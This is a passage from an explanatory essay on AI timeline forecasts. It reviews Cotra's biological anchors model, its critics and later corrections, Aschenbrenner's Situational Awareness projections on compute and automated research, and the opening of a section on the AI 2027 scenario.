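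The horizon, or the length of each training experience, was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. She could imagine anything from one second to several years. The case for a long horizon is that a transformative model must learn new skills efficiently, as people do, and GPT-3 was trained on about 3,000 years' worth of reading but was not much use in most jobs. Evolution presumably selected animals for their ability to learn, with feedback only once a generation. If training has to copy that, each experience might last months or years.

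However, people can give a model quick feedback on work whose results come much later, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing their teeth. A model that answers customer service calls could learn mostly from a few minutes of conversation at a time. Cotra also suggested that researchers could train a model on short steps of reasoning and chain them together to reach difficult conclusions, an approach similar to that of the "reasoning" models that OpenAI and others released from late 2024. She split the range into short, medium and long horizons, with medians of about 32 seconds, 9 hours and one year. The compute needed varies by a factor of ten million across the three.

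The lifetime anchor is based on the computation a human brain does while growing up. A brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, does 10^24 FLOP. That was only about ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft program. Cotra raised the figure about a thousandfold, partly because neural networks need far more data than children. She was still sceptical of the anchor, because companies could already afford compute on roughly this scale and would have bought it if it could produce something as valuable as transformative AI. She ruled out training requirements below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP and lowered the probability of those up to 10^27.

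The genome anchor assumes a brain-sized amount of computation but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, with a horizon of years. The rationale is that evolution searched among small genomes that grow into large brains, and researchers might be able to do something similar. Cotra doubted this because she estimated that, if it were easy, somebody could have trained the video-game learner for a little over $2 million.

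The evolution anchor is an estimate of all the computation done by animal brains since the first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago. Cotra estimated that most of it took place in tiny animals such as nematode worms. She assumed that 10^21 of them were alive at any time, each doing 10,000 FLOP per second, for a combined 10^25 FLOP per second over about 10^16 seconds.

| Anchor | Median FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms | Cotra's weight |
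|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | | 10% |

Each anchor is a distribution several orders of magnitude wide, so the medians leave out a lot of uncertainty. Cotra says plainly that the weights are judgements. She regarded the long-horizon network as a cautious default and thought there was an 80% chance that it, or one needing less compute, would be enough. For the last row, she pessimistically assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

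### When a developer could afford it

Three trends determine when a developer can pay for that much compute. Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025 and that the price of compute would then halve every two and a half years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost about $1 billion in 2025, up from perhaps $20 million at the end of 2020, and then to double in cost every two years until it approached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the compute needed every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, and capped the total gain at between a hundredfold and a hundred-thousandfold.

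A simplified calculation for the medium-horizon anchor shows how these fit together. In 2025, a billion dollars buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Better algorithms will by then have cut the requirement from 3 × 10^34 to about 5 × 10^33 FLOP, which is still 13 million times too much. Spending then doubles every 2 years, FLOP per dollar every 2.5 years, and the requirement halves every 2 years, so each year the gap shrinks by a factor of:

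2^(1/2 + 1/2.5 + 1/2) = 2^1.4 ≈ 2.6

Thirteen million is about 2^23.7, so the gap closes in 23.7 / 1.4 ≈ 17 years, around 2042. Cotra's limits on spending and algorithmic progress would delay this slightly. The overall median is later still because it includes more demanding anchors and a 10% chance that none of the anchors is enough.

Combining all the anchors in this way gave Cotra a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors* (2022) by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. She rounded the median to 2050. She also gave a conservative version with a median of 2090 and an aggressive one with a median of 2040. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that the chance of transformative AI by 2036 was 2% in the conservative version and 45% in the aggressive one.

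### The revision to 2040

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI forward by a decade, to 2040. She gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

Her most important reason was that she now required less of the model. In 2020 she had imagined one that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research itself. Suppose human researchers would need ten years to build an AI scientist. If automated developers made the field ten times as fast, it would need one year, so the AI scientist would follow almost automatically. Automating one field should also take a smaller model than automating all of them.

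A lower bar made short horizons more plausible, because an AI that writes and tests machine-learning code does not need to learn wholly new skills as efficiently as a person does. Cotra also gave explicit weight to the possibility that a much larger GPT-style text predictor would be enough. She noted that AI had improved on some benchmarks faster than forecasters expected.

Other evidence moved her forecast in the opposite direction. She now thought a billion-dollar training run by 2025 was less likely, and she was surprised, a few months before ChatGPT came out, that companies had not done more to sell language models as assistants and coding tools.

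DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla experiments also pushed Cotra's date later. They showed that developers were training models on too little data for their size, and that correcting this gave better models for the same compute. The later date puzzled some readers, one of whom asked how a more efficient way to train could delay AGI. It can in Cotra's model because the model fixes the size of the network by comparison with the brain, so if each parameter needs more data, the whole run needs more compute. Fixing a level of performance instead would give an earlier date, and that seems the more natural reading of the result.

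Her main reasons did not include the rate of algorithmic progress. A reader of the update raised what proved to be an important question about the model, asking whether she still thought algorithmic efficiency doubled only every two and a half years when newer data suggested about one year.

### Davidson's feedback loop and the report card

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, published a model in which AI affects the trends that Cotra had treated as independent of it. As AI becomes able to do more of the tasks in hardware and software research, it adds to the research workforce and speeds up progress, which in turn lets AI do more of the tasks. According to Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026), this moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

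Adding the loop can only bring the date forward. If the last three orders of magnitude would take 5.4 years at the ordinary pace, and AI doubles that pace throughout, the loop saves 2.7 years. It would save more if AI started to help earlier or sped up progress more.

In 2025 someone whom Alexander calls John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's figures for 2020 to 2025 and projections of companies' planned spending. Many of the corrections also apply to Cotra's model.

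| Growth per year | Assumed by Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute in the largest training runs | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The figure 3.6 appears twice by coincidence, and the 2.8 is 3.6 divided by 1.3. Cotra and Davidson were close on how fast spending would rise and prices would fall, even though the spending forecast must have looked extravagant in 2020. They left out the growing length of training runs, which accounts for most of the shortfall in physical compute. Their main error was in forecasting algorithmic progress. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, its median moved to 2030.

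A rough calculation shows why the growth rate matters so much. It is an illustration and leaves out the ceilings and feedback in the real models. Alexander describes the distance from the AI of 2020 to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude. The number of years needed to cover it is:

years = 12 / log₁₀(yearly growth)

An increase of 12 orders of magnitude takes 12 / 0.556 ≈ 21.6 years at 3.6-fold yearly growth and 12 / 1.029 ≈ 11.7 years at 10.7-fold. Starting in 2020, the faster rate moves the arrival date from about 2042 to about 2032. Correcting only algorithmic progress raises yearly growth to about 8.3-fold and cuts the time to 13.1 years. Correcting only physical compute cuts it to 17.9 years.

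The same sum works for each of Cotra's anchors. Here the starting point is GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP in mid-2020, and growth never slows:

| Anchor | Reached at 3.6-fold growth | Reached at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2040 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2038 |

Cotra's cumulative weights pass 50% at the medium-horizon anchor, which gives a median of 2040 at the slower rate and 2031 at the faster one. Her published median was later than 2040 because she expected growth to slow after 2025. The lifetime anchor's date in the last column has passed without anything like an industrial revolution, so Cotra was probably right to give it only 5%. The date for the short-horizon anchor, which she gave 20%, is about a year away.

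Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, which proved badly wrong, was based mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. By 2019 it took 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of between two and three and a half years. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a simple benchmark but not on a transformative task, which nobody has yet achieved and which might need progress in several areas at once.

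Halving every 16 months means improving about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra lowered this rate to 1.3, which accounts for roughly a third of the error on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from her source, which gave 1.7 instead of 3.0. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold depending on the task, and matching AlexNet was an easy task where researchers had already found most of the savings. Cotra had written that she had done very little research into algorithmic trends and had spent less time on them than on any other part of the model.

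Even 3.0-fold progress a year may be too low. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* draws on several estimates to arrive at about fourfold a year, perhaps over sixfold if some methods help only at larger scales. With 4.5-fold progress a year and the same growth in physical compute, covering the twelve orders of magnitude would take just under ten years.

### One or two inputs, and how sure to be of them

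The report card supports a complaint that the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist had made years before. The complaint was mainly about Moore's law, the long trend of falling computing costs. If it continues for decades, nostalgebraist argued, enough compute for almost any anchor eventually becomes affordable, and the rest of the report makes little difference. Alexander thinks this was wrong about Moore's law, which has mattered less than spending and algorithms. But nostalgebraist's broader point was that an elaborate model could depend on one or two inputs that were largely guesses. The critique also mentioned in passing that the algorithmic forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers.

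The compute requirement matters just as much. Kokotajlo has said that replacing only Cotra's distribution over the FLOP needed gives a median of about 2030. Crox also got 2030, from Davidson's model, by changing the growth rates. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, the slower trends expected by forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament would move Cotra's median to about 2090. The agreement on 2030 is not much evidence that either version is right, because two quite different changes produced the date that many people now believe.

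Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, objected that the model was overconfident because it treated the halving times for compute prices and algorithms as single fixed numbers. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* had made the same objection earlier. Cotra included almost no uncertainty in these trends, although the comment quotes her describing her forecasts of them as "much more tentative and unstable" than her distributions for the compute needed.

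This objection has probably held up best. If Cotra had given a 25% chance in 2020 to growth of 10.7-fold a year, and the gap was twelve orders of magnitude, her forecast would have given a 25% chance of arrival by about 2032. Her model gave 10% by 2031. The aggressive version allowed for faster trends but did not feed into the main forecast, so people who quoted the headline date were relying on a distribution that was too narrow. Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data, also expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did.

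Economist David Roodman reviewed the draft in April 2020. According to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, his main criticism was of its "ecumenical" approach, which gives every anchor some weight. Alexander replies to this kind of objection that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the medium-horizon one barely changes the answer. This is true of the median but less true of the early and late tails, and the early tail matters most to anyone deciding whether to prepare for AI soon.

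### Does the model at least set bounds?

Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, accepted most of the criticisms but defended the model as a way to set bounds on when transformative AI might arrive. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he conceded that the model behaves as if developers will build transformative AI by brute-force trial and error in one enormous run, with compute as the only obstacle. He thought that very unlikely. He expected narrow AI systems to spread through the economy, attract money and data, and gradually become more general, until some combination of them could automate enough of science.

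He used the model to decide which probabilities he could take seriously:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about two thirds | one third to 90% |

The argument for the lower ends of the ranges is good. On Cotra's figures, developers will be "swimming in compute" by 2060, with enough for the largest training runs anyone thinks necessary, and will have had forty years to solve the other problems. Anyone who gives transformative AI a 5% chance by then needs a specific reason to think something other than compute will prevent it. Nothing since has weakened this argument, and faster compute growth strengthens it.

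The upper ends of the probability ranges have held up badly. Karnofsky had little sympathy for anyone who gave more than 50% by 2036, partly because long-horizon training looked unaffordable by then. But that depends on the growth rates, and at 10.7-fold growth a developer reaches even the long-horizon anchor around 2035. Kokotajlo's median of 2030, given in early 2026, lies well outside the range, and though he is at the early end of opinion, he is hardly alone there. A model that treats compute as the only obstacle can therefore show that a late date would be surprising, but it can show the same of an early date only if it gets the trends right and assumes that nobody finds a method that needs less compute.

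### Yudkowsky's objection and Alexander's verdict

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI safety field, thought the whole method worthless. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, an invented dialogue in which he argues with Open Philanthropy and others, he says that people have been producing such estimates for decades. In Alexander's paraphrase, two years before the end of the world somebody will publish another, equally uninformative estimate that AGI is thirty years away.

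He had two main reasons. The first was that brains, evolution and AI laboratories use computation so differently that the total for one cannot be used to estimate the total for another. Evolution, for example, worked through animals such as nematodes eating each other, which has little in common with scientists running experiments. The second was that AI advances through new paradigms, which can change the compute required too much for a smooth trend in efficiency to describe, just as no amount of money would have bought a working aeroplane in 1900.

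In Alexander's summary of the dialogue, Open Philanthropy answers the second point by saying that Cotra's model already has a term for algorithmic progress, with costs halving every two to three years. It adds that the model is not very sensitive to that term and that sceptics can set it as high as they like. Yudkowsky wrote these lines for his opponents, so Cotra should not be held to them. But the report card shows that the claim of low sensitivity was wrong, because that term alone accounted for 8.5 of the 9.9 years in the illustrative calculation.

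Yudkowsky expected AGI earlier than Cotra did, though he avoided giving many numbers. Alexander mentions a bet Yudkowsky offered, not entirely seriously, at even odds on 2030. By most definitions, AGI has not arrived or its arrival is disputed, so nobody can yet score the two dates. Informed opinion in December 2026 is much closer to Yudkowsky's view than to Cotra's, but it is harder to judge whether his forecast has done better for the reasons he gave.

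In *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (February 2026), Alexander, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues that Cotra got nearly all the strange and difficult parts right. He says AI did improve through compute and steadily better algorithms, that one number, effective compute, could track both, and that no new paradigm has overturned the scaling laws. He counts only two "kinks" in progress. The first came around 2010, when training runs began to grow much faster, and Cotra had already allowed for it. The second came around 2024, when models began to use much more compute while answering, and he considers it too small to explain the forecast's error. Yudkowsky had argued that timelines would be short either because deep learning worked quickly or because researchers would replace it. Alexander thinks the first happened, so Yudkowsky's conclusion was right even though the predicted paradigm shift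 never came.

Alexander therefore treats the forecast as a good model with one bad number in it. He finds this encouraging for forecasting, since correcting two inputs gives a date that would have looked prophetic in 2020. It is also a warning, because the smaller errors were all in the same direction as the large one. He also argues that the anchors themselves look sensible, because METR's measurements rule out a horizon of seconds and AGI probably doesn't need one of years. That comparison is loose, since METR's horizon is the length of task a finished model can do, while Cotra's is the length of experience a model needs in training.

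A reply on LessWrong disputes nearly all of this. It argues that the 2024 change was the kind Yudkowsky had been talking about. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before, yet AI progress sped up. The reply also objects to the averaging. Averaging makes sense for several noisy measurements of one quantity, but the nematode calculation should have made readers distrust the process that generated the other anchors too, even if errors in opposite directions cancel out. On this view, forecasts deserve credit for being correct, and Cotra's, which was not, deserves no extra credit for its 169 pages of equations.

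Commenters objected, and one pointed out that using more compute when a model answers soon costs more than hiring people, so it can give AI a one-time gain of perhaps two years' progress without changing the long-run trend.

Evidence from later in 2026 supports both sides. OpenAI's gains between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came mainly from the later stages of training, which favours the reply, because a model built around one big pretraining run does not describe those stages well. But pretraining has sped up again since February 2026, so the older source of progress that Cotra relied on has not run out.

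The dispute over method is harder to settle, because the corrected model used data from 2020 to 2025 to produce a date that people already believed by 2025. It has not yet predicted anything that its critics did not also predict. Its next test is the short-horizon anchor, which comes within reach around 2028 at the measured rate of growth. Cotra gave that anchor a one in five chance of being correct.

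## Forecasts that more compute would bring superintelligence

Cotra estimated when transformative AI would arrive by estimating when a developer could afford enough compute. Starting in 2023, people at the leading AI companies published earlier dates for superintelligence. Their main reason was similar, that models kept improving as developers spent more on them.

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), chief executive Sam Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that within ten years AI systems could conceivably surpass experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. OpenAI made a stronger forecast that July in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), writing that superintelligence seemed far off but that the company believed it "could arrive this decade". OpenAI set up a team to work out within four years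 how to control such a system, and promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged a lot of uncertainty about the speed of development and said it had chosen superintelligence, rather than AGI, as the more difficult target, so the date was at least partly a planning assumption.

Altman's next forecast, in his September 2024 blog post *The Intelligence Age*, was vaguer. He wrote that superintelligence could be "a few thousand days" away, as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*. Two thousand days from then is March 2030, and five thousand is the middle of 2038. His stated reason was that deep learning had worked and "got predictably better with scale".

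All three statements are almost impossible to score, because they are only about what could happen, give no probability, and have deadlines that haven't passed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, listed as a contributor in the July 2023 announcement, later made the argument in enough detail to check.

### Counting orders of magnitude

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in spring 2024, by his account after he shared a security memo with its board. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay. His investment firm stands to gain if his forecast is right, which is a reason to check his numbers but doesn't make them wrong.

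The first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, argues that it is "strikingly plausible" that models will be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. Aschenbrenner reached that date by counting orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases, in effective compute. A threefold increase counts as half an order, since multiplying by three twice gives roughly ten. He estimated the gain between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and then the gain he expected by the end of 2027:

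| Source of improvement | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5 to 4 orders | 2 to 3 orders |
| Better training methods | 1 to 2 orders | 1 to 3 orders |
| Effective compute in total | 4.5 to 6 orders | 3 to 6 orders, best guess 5 |
| Better use of the model | From text predictor to chatbot | From chatbot to remote worker |

He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He argued that another jump of the same size should produce a model that outperforms people with doctorates.

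His best guess of five orders of magnitude is a little high. His two trends, in physical compute and in training methods, each add about half an order a year, which makes four orders in four years. Reaching five requires either a computing cluster costing over $100 billion, which he called only plausible, or starting the count in 2022, when OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4. His yearly rate of tenfold growth in effective compute was good. It is close to Epoch AI's 10.7-fold for 2020 to 2025 and far above the 3.6-fold that had made Cotra's forecast too late.

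Aschenbrenner called the last row of the table "unhobbling", meaning removing obvious handicaps that stop a model from using abilities it already has. One example is letting a model write out its reasoning, which he estimated helped on mathematics problems as much as a more than tenfold increase in compute. Another is training on human feedback, since people preferred a small model trained this way to an untreated model over a hundred times larger. He also cited METR's tests of GPT-4 on practical tasks, in which the score rose from 5% for the raw model to 20% for the released version and nearly 40% with later training and tools.

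He expected models to overcome three more handicaps. They would learn the background of a job as a new employee does, use a computer as people do, and think for much longer before answering. In 2024 a model could usefully produce a few hundred tokens of reasoning, which he equated with a few minutes of human thought. A few million tokens, four orders of magnitude more, would equal several months. A 2021 experiment with the board game Hex had found that 1.2 extra orders of magnitude of compute during play could replace one order of magnitude in training. At that rate, four more orders of magnitude of thinking would equal about three of training compute, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

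The forecast makes three assumptions, any of which could be wrong. The first is that effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, which depends on money, chips and research. The second is that this growth keeps improving ability at about the same rate as before. Scaling laws don't guarantee that, because they describe prediction error. The third is that the distance from GPT-4 to an AI researcher is about as large as the distance from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Aschenbrenner's comparison of models to schoolchildren can't establish this, and he admits that it is highly imperfect. If the distance is seven orders of magnitude instead of five, the same trends would produce an AI researcher two years later.

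He argued that people who didn't know how much more compute AGI would need should spread their uncertainty over orders of magnitude of compute, not over years. Suppose someone thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive at each of the next 15 orders of magnitude after GPT-4. Each order then has a chance of about 6.7%, which is also the chance per year if compute grows by one order a year. He expected growth to slow in the early 2030s because companies can't multiply their spending forever, and at a quarter of an order a year the chance falls to 1.7% per year. The most likely year for AGI is therefore in this decade, even for someone quite unsure. The same reasoning implies that if AGI hasn't arrived by the early 2030s, it could be a long way off.

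### From automated researchers to superintelligence

The second claim is that AI able to do AI research would lead to superintelligence within about a year. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimated that by 2027 companies could run AI equivalent to 100 million human researchers working day and night. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, that is 14 trillion tokens a day, nearly as many as Meta used to train Llama 3. He thought these AI researchers could make ten years of progress in training methods, about five orders of magnitude, in one year.

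Someone can accept the first claim and reject this one, or the reverse. Steady scaling might produce superintelligence without a sudden acceleration, and Altman's "few thousand days" forecast requires only that. Or scaling might stall below human level, leaving no automated researchers to speed up progress.

Aschenbrenner says the most important bottleneck is the supply of chips for experiments, because a million times more researchers would have to share the same chips and many would end up waiting for results. His friend James Bradbury pointed out that tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning but contribute little to the leading companies' progress, presumably because they lack compute. Aschenbrenner replied that most academics had worked on other topics and did not know the companies' methods. He also thought that automated researchers would run smaller experiments,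 make fewer mistakes and choose experiments better. Colleagues at AI companies had told him that avoiding bugs and low-value runs would cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. He estimated that a million times more research effort would make progress ten times faster.

Another objection is that ideas get harder to find, so the acceleration would fade. He answered with a rough calculation. Training methods became about 100 times more efficient in four years, while a leading company's research effort grew perhaps tenfold. If AI does the research, a 100-fold gain in efficiency lets the same chips run 100 times as many automated researchers. The next 100-fold gain needs only ten times as many, so each round of progress makes the next one faster.

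This credits all the progress to researchers. The companies' compute also grew about 100-fold over four years on his trend, and some of it went into experiments. A simple formula, which is not his, shows how much this matters:

research input = researchers^w × experiment compute^(1−w)

Here w, between 0 and 1, is the importance of researchers relative to chips. If experiment compute grew as fast as training compute, the input over those four years grew by 10^w × 100^(1−w), or 10^(2−w), and produced one 100-fold gain. Once AI does the research, a 100-fold gain multiplies the researchers by 100 but adds no chips, so the input grows by 100^w, or 10^(2w). Progress speeds up only if 2w is greater than 2 − w, that is, if w is above two thirds. If w is one half, the next gain needs about 32 times the input but the last one supplied only ten times, so progress slows. The threshold stays at two thirds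 even if the efficiency gains are counted as extra experiment compute, as Aschenbrenner would count them, because past research benefited in the same way.

It is hard to estimate w from past data because companies have increased staff and chips together. Aschenbrenner's fallback argument is that the initial burst would be enormous even if it later faded. If w is one half, a million times more researchers would still mean a thousand times more research input. I find this the better argument of the two, though it applies the formula far beyond anything anyone has observed.

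He also described a slower version, in which the last tenth of a researcher's job is hard to automate:

| Period | What AI does | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–27 | Most engineering, with blind spots elsewhere | 1.5 to 2 times faster |
| 2027–28 | More than 90% of research | At least 3 times faster |
| 2028–29 | All of it, followed by superintelligence | At least 10 times faster |

METR's late-2026 estimate that AI had nearly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic is about what the first row predicts.

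### Chips, power and money

*Situational Awareness* also gives dates for the hardware. Aschenbrenner extended the growth of the largest training clusters, measured in H100s, the Nvidia chip that AI companies were buying in 2024:

| Year | Chips in the largest cluster | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 | 0.1 gigawatts | Billions of dollars |
| 2026 | 1 million | 1 gigawatt | Tens of billions |
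| 2028 | 10 million | 10 gigawatts | Hundreds of billions |
| 2030 | 100 million | 100 gigawatts | Over $1 trillion |

The last cluster would use more than a fifth of the electricity the United States now generates. He expected total investment in AI to grow more slowly, roughly doubling each year from about $150 billion in 2024 to about $500 billion in 2026.

By mid-2025, spending was in line with his trend. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $320 billion that year, though not all of it in AI, compared with the roughly $300 billion his trend implied for the whole world. The largest single clusters were behind, with xAI and Meta each having about 100,000 chips working together instead of the 300,000 the trend implied.

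Training runs kept pace anyway, which is possible because a developer can run a smaller cluster for longer. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* described xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest run up to then and estimated its compute at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is roughly 25 times GPT-4's compute, an increase of 1.4 orders of magnitude in the three years or so since OpenAI trained GPT-4. Aschenbrenner's rate of half an order a year would give 1.5. To reach the two or three orders he expected by the end of 2027, a company would have to train a model with 4 to 40 times Grok 4's compute.

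The longer-term figures are at least physically possible. Epoch AI calculated that a ten-gigawatt cluster could complete a 5 × 10^28 FLOP run in about 100 days. An older Epoch AI forecast, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, concluded that runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That is 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, the same ratio as between Aschenbrenner's 2030 cluster and the 2022 one. Epoch AI added that developers might not spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

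*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a scorecard updated in August 2026, found strong support for most of Aschenbrenner's technical and infrastructure forecasts and little for his political ones. He had said that electricity would limit the American build-out more than chips would, and that natural gas would have to supply the power. Since then, manufacturers of large gas turbines have sold their output through 2027, and Meta has ordered ten gas plants for a data centre in Louisiana planned at 7.5 gigawatts. He had also expected the American government to absorb the leading AI laboratories into a national project by 2027 or 2028. That deadline has not passed, but by May 2026 no such project had formed, the laboratories had not merged, and Congress had not provided trillions of dollars.

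The scorecard also raises the possibility that Aschenbrenner had simply heard things in San Francisco. But it still credits him with foresight, mainly for forecasting that models would use far more compute to think before they answer.

### Where the extra ability came from

That forecast came true within months. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow*, o1, o3 and o4-mini were all built on the same base model, GPT-4o. Their gains therefore came from further training and longer reasoning, without a larger pretraining run.

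Scores on GPQA, a benchmark of doctoral-level science questions, show how much that achieved. When Aschenbrenner wrote, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored about 60% and specialists with doctorates about 80%. He expected models to beat the benchmark within a generation or two. By May 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had scored 94.3% using extended reasoning.

The mix of causes surprised people, probably including Aschenbrenner. He had expected growth in effective compute to keep producing better base models, with better use of those models as a separate gain. Instead, OpenAI's base models barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and most of the progress came from using them better. Counting all three sources still gave a better forecast than counting pretraining compute alone, although better use of the models has no natural unit and Aschenbrenner could only guess its size.

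Models still can't learn a job over months as an employee does, and his forecast depended most on removing that limitation.

### The case that scaling runs out

In a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI (Voss, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*).

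This large majority directly challenges the view that bigger models alone will be enough. How far it contradicts Aschenbrenner depends on what respondents meant by "current approaches". If they meant larger pretraining runs on internet text, he partly agreed with them, since he wrote that this method would reach its limit without something new. If they meant neural networks trained by any known method, including reinforcement learning, they disagreed with him outright. The question also sets no date, so a researcher who expects a new method next year could have given the same answer as one who expects AGI in 2100.

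The sceptics' best argument concerns data. Developers get the most from a given amount of compute when they increase the model's size and its training text in equal proportion, so 100 times more compute calls for about ten times more text. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, and ten times that is more than 150 trillion. Common Crawl, a widely used copy of much of the web, held a little over 100 trillion, or about 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates. Developers can repeat the text, but academic work cited by Aschenbrenner found almost no benefit after about 16 repetitions.

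He saw a "very real chance" that this problem would stall progress. He was still optimistic, because a model skims a textbook once, whereas a student reads a page, thinks about it, tries the exercises and goes back. He thought training that resembled the student's method should need much less text. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is one version of this, and it worked, at least for mathematics and programming.

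A broader expert panel reached a more mixed conclusion in 2026. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) publishes a report every five years, and Smith (2026) lists the main findings of the latest. The panel credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI over the past five years, but says that it is now running into limits of data and compute. According to the panel, these limits are shifting frontier work towards reasoning and towards using compute when a model answers. The panel also says that few people predicted where AI would be today.

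### Pretraining speeds up again

The panel's description fits 2023 to 2025 well but 2026 less well, because prediction error has fallen much faster since February, according to figures OpenAI published in November.

Models have gained useful abilities as their error has fallen. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for over a year when it upgraded to one with an error of about 0.76, and answers to long-standing questions then began to arrive one after another. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects more new abilities at errors between 0.70 and 0.68, but says the company doesn't know what they will be. At the 2026 rate, error would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in a little over five months, compared with more than three years at the earlier rate.

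These figures count against the view that pretraining had stopped producing gains. They are weaker evidence that more compute caused the acceleration. OpenAI attributes it mainly to long-term investment in research and compute and partly to automation, without separating the contributions. A new training method and a larger cluster can lower the error by the same amount, and Aschenbrenner's count of effective compute would treat them alike. Someone who thinks AGI needs new ideas could reasonably say that researchers found some in 2026. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that scores may not be comparable between companies, because they train on different mixtures of data and divide text into tokens differently.

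The first real evidence for the second claim is now appearing. Pachocki said that AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's latest models, and that a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. Aschenbrenner had expected automated research by the end of that year. But in another 2026 publication, OpenAI described two obstacles that he had tried to address: the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time, and compute may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

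If AI does a share s of research instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes 1/(1 − s) times as fast. Automating half the work doubles the pace, and automating 90% could raise it tenfold. Aschenbrenner predicted a speedup of only threefold or a little more at 90%, so he had already allowed for much waiting and checking. If AI is doing more than 90% of research at the leading companies by 2028 and progress is still only about twice as fast as it was without AI, the most likely reason will be a shortage of chips for experiments. His forecast of superintelligence by 2029 will then be in doubt, even though the automated researcher he predicted will have arrived nearly on time.

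## The AI 2027 scenario and its revisions

Aschenbrenner argued from trend lines that AI would be doing AI research by about 2027. In April 2025 five forecasters made a similar argument in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a dated scenario of how an American company might reach superintelligence by December 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, who led the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative, also wrote numerical forecasts to support it. In December 2025 their group, the AI Futures Project, postponed its forecast dates by several years. It brought them forward in April and August 2026, and by November 2026 its forecast was 2027 again.

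### The story

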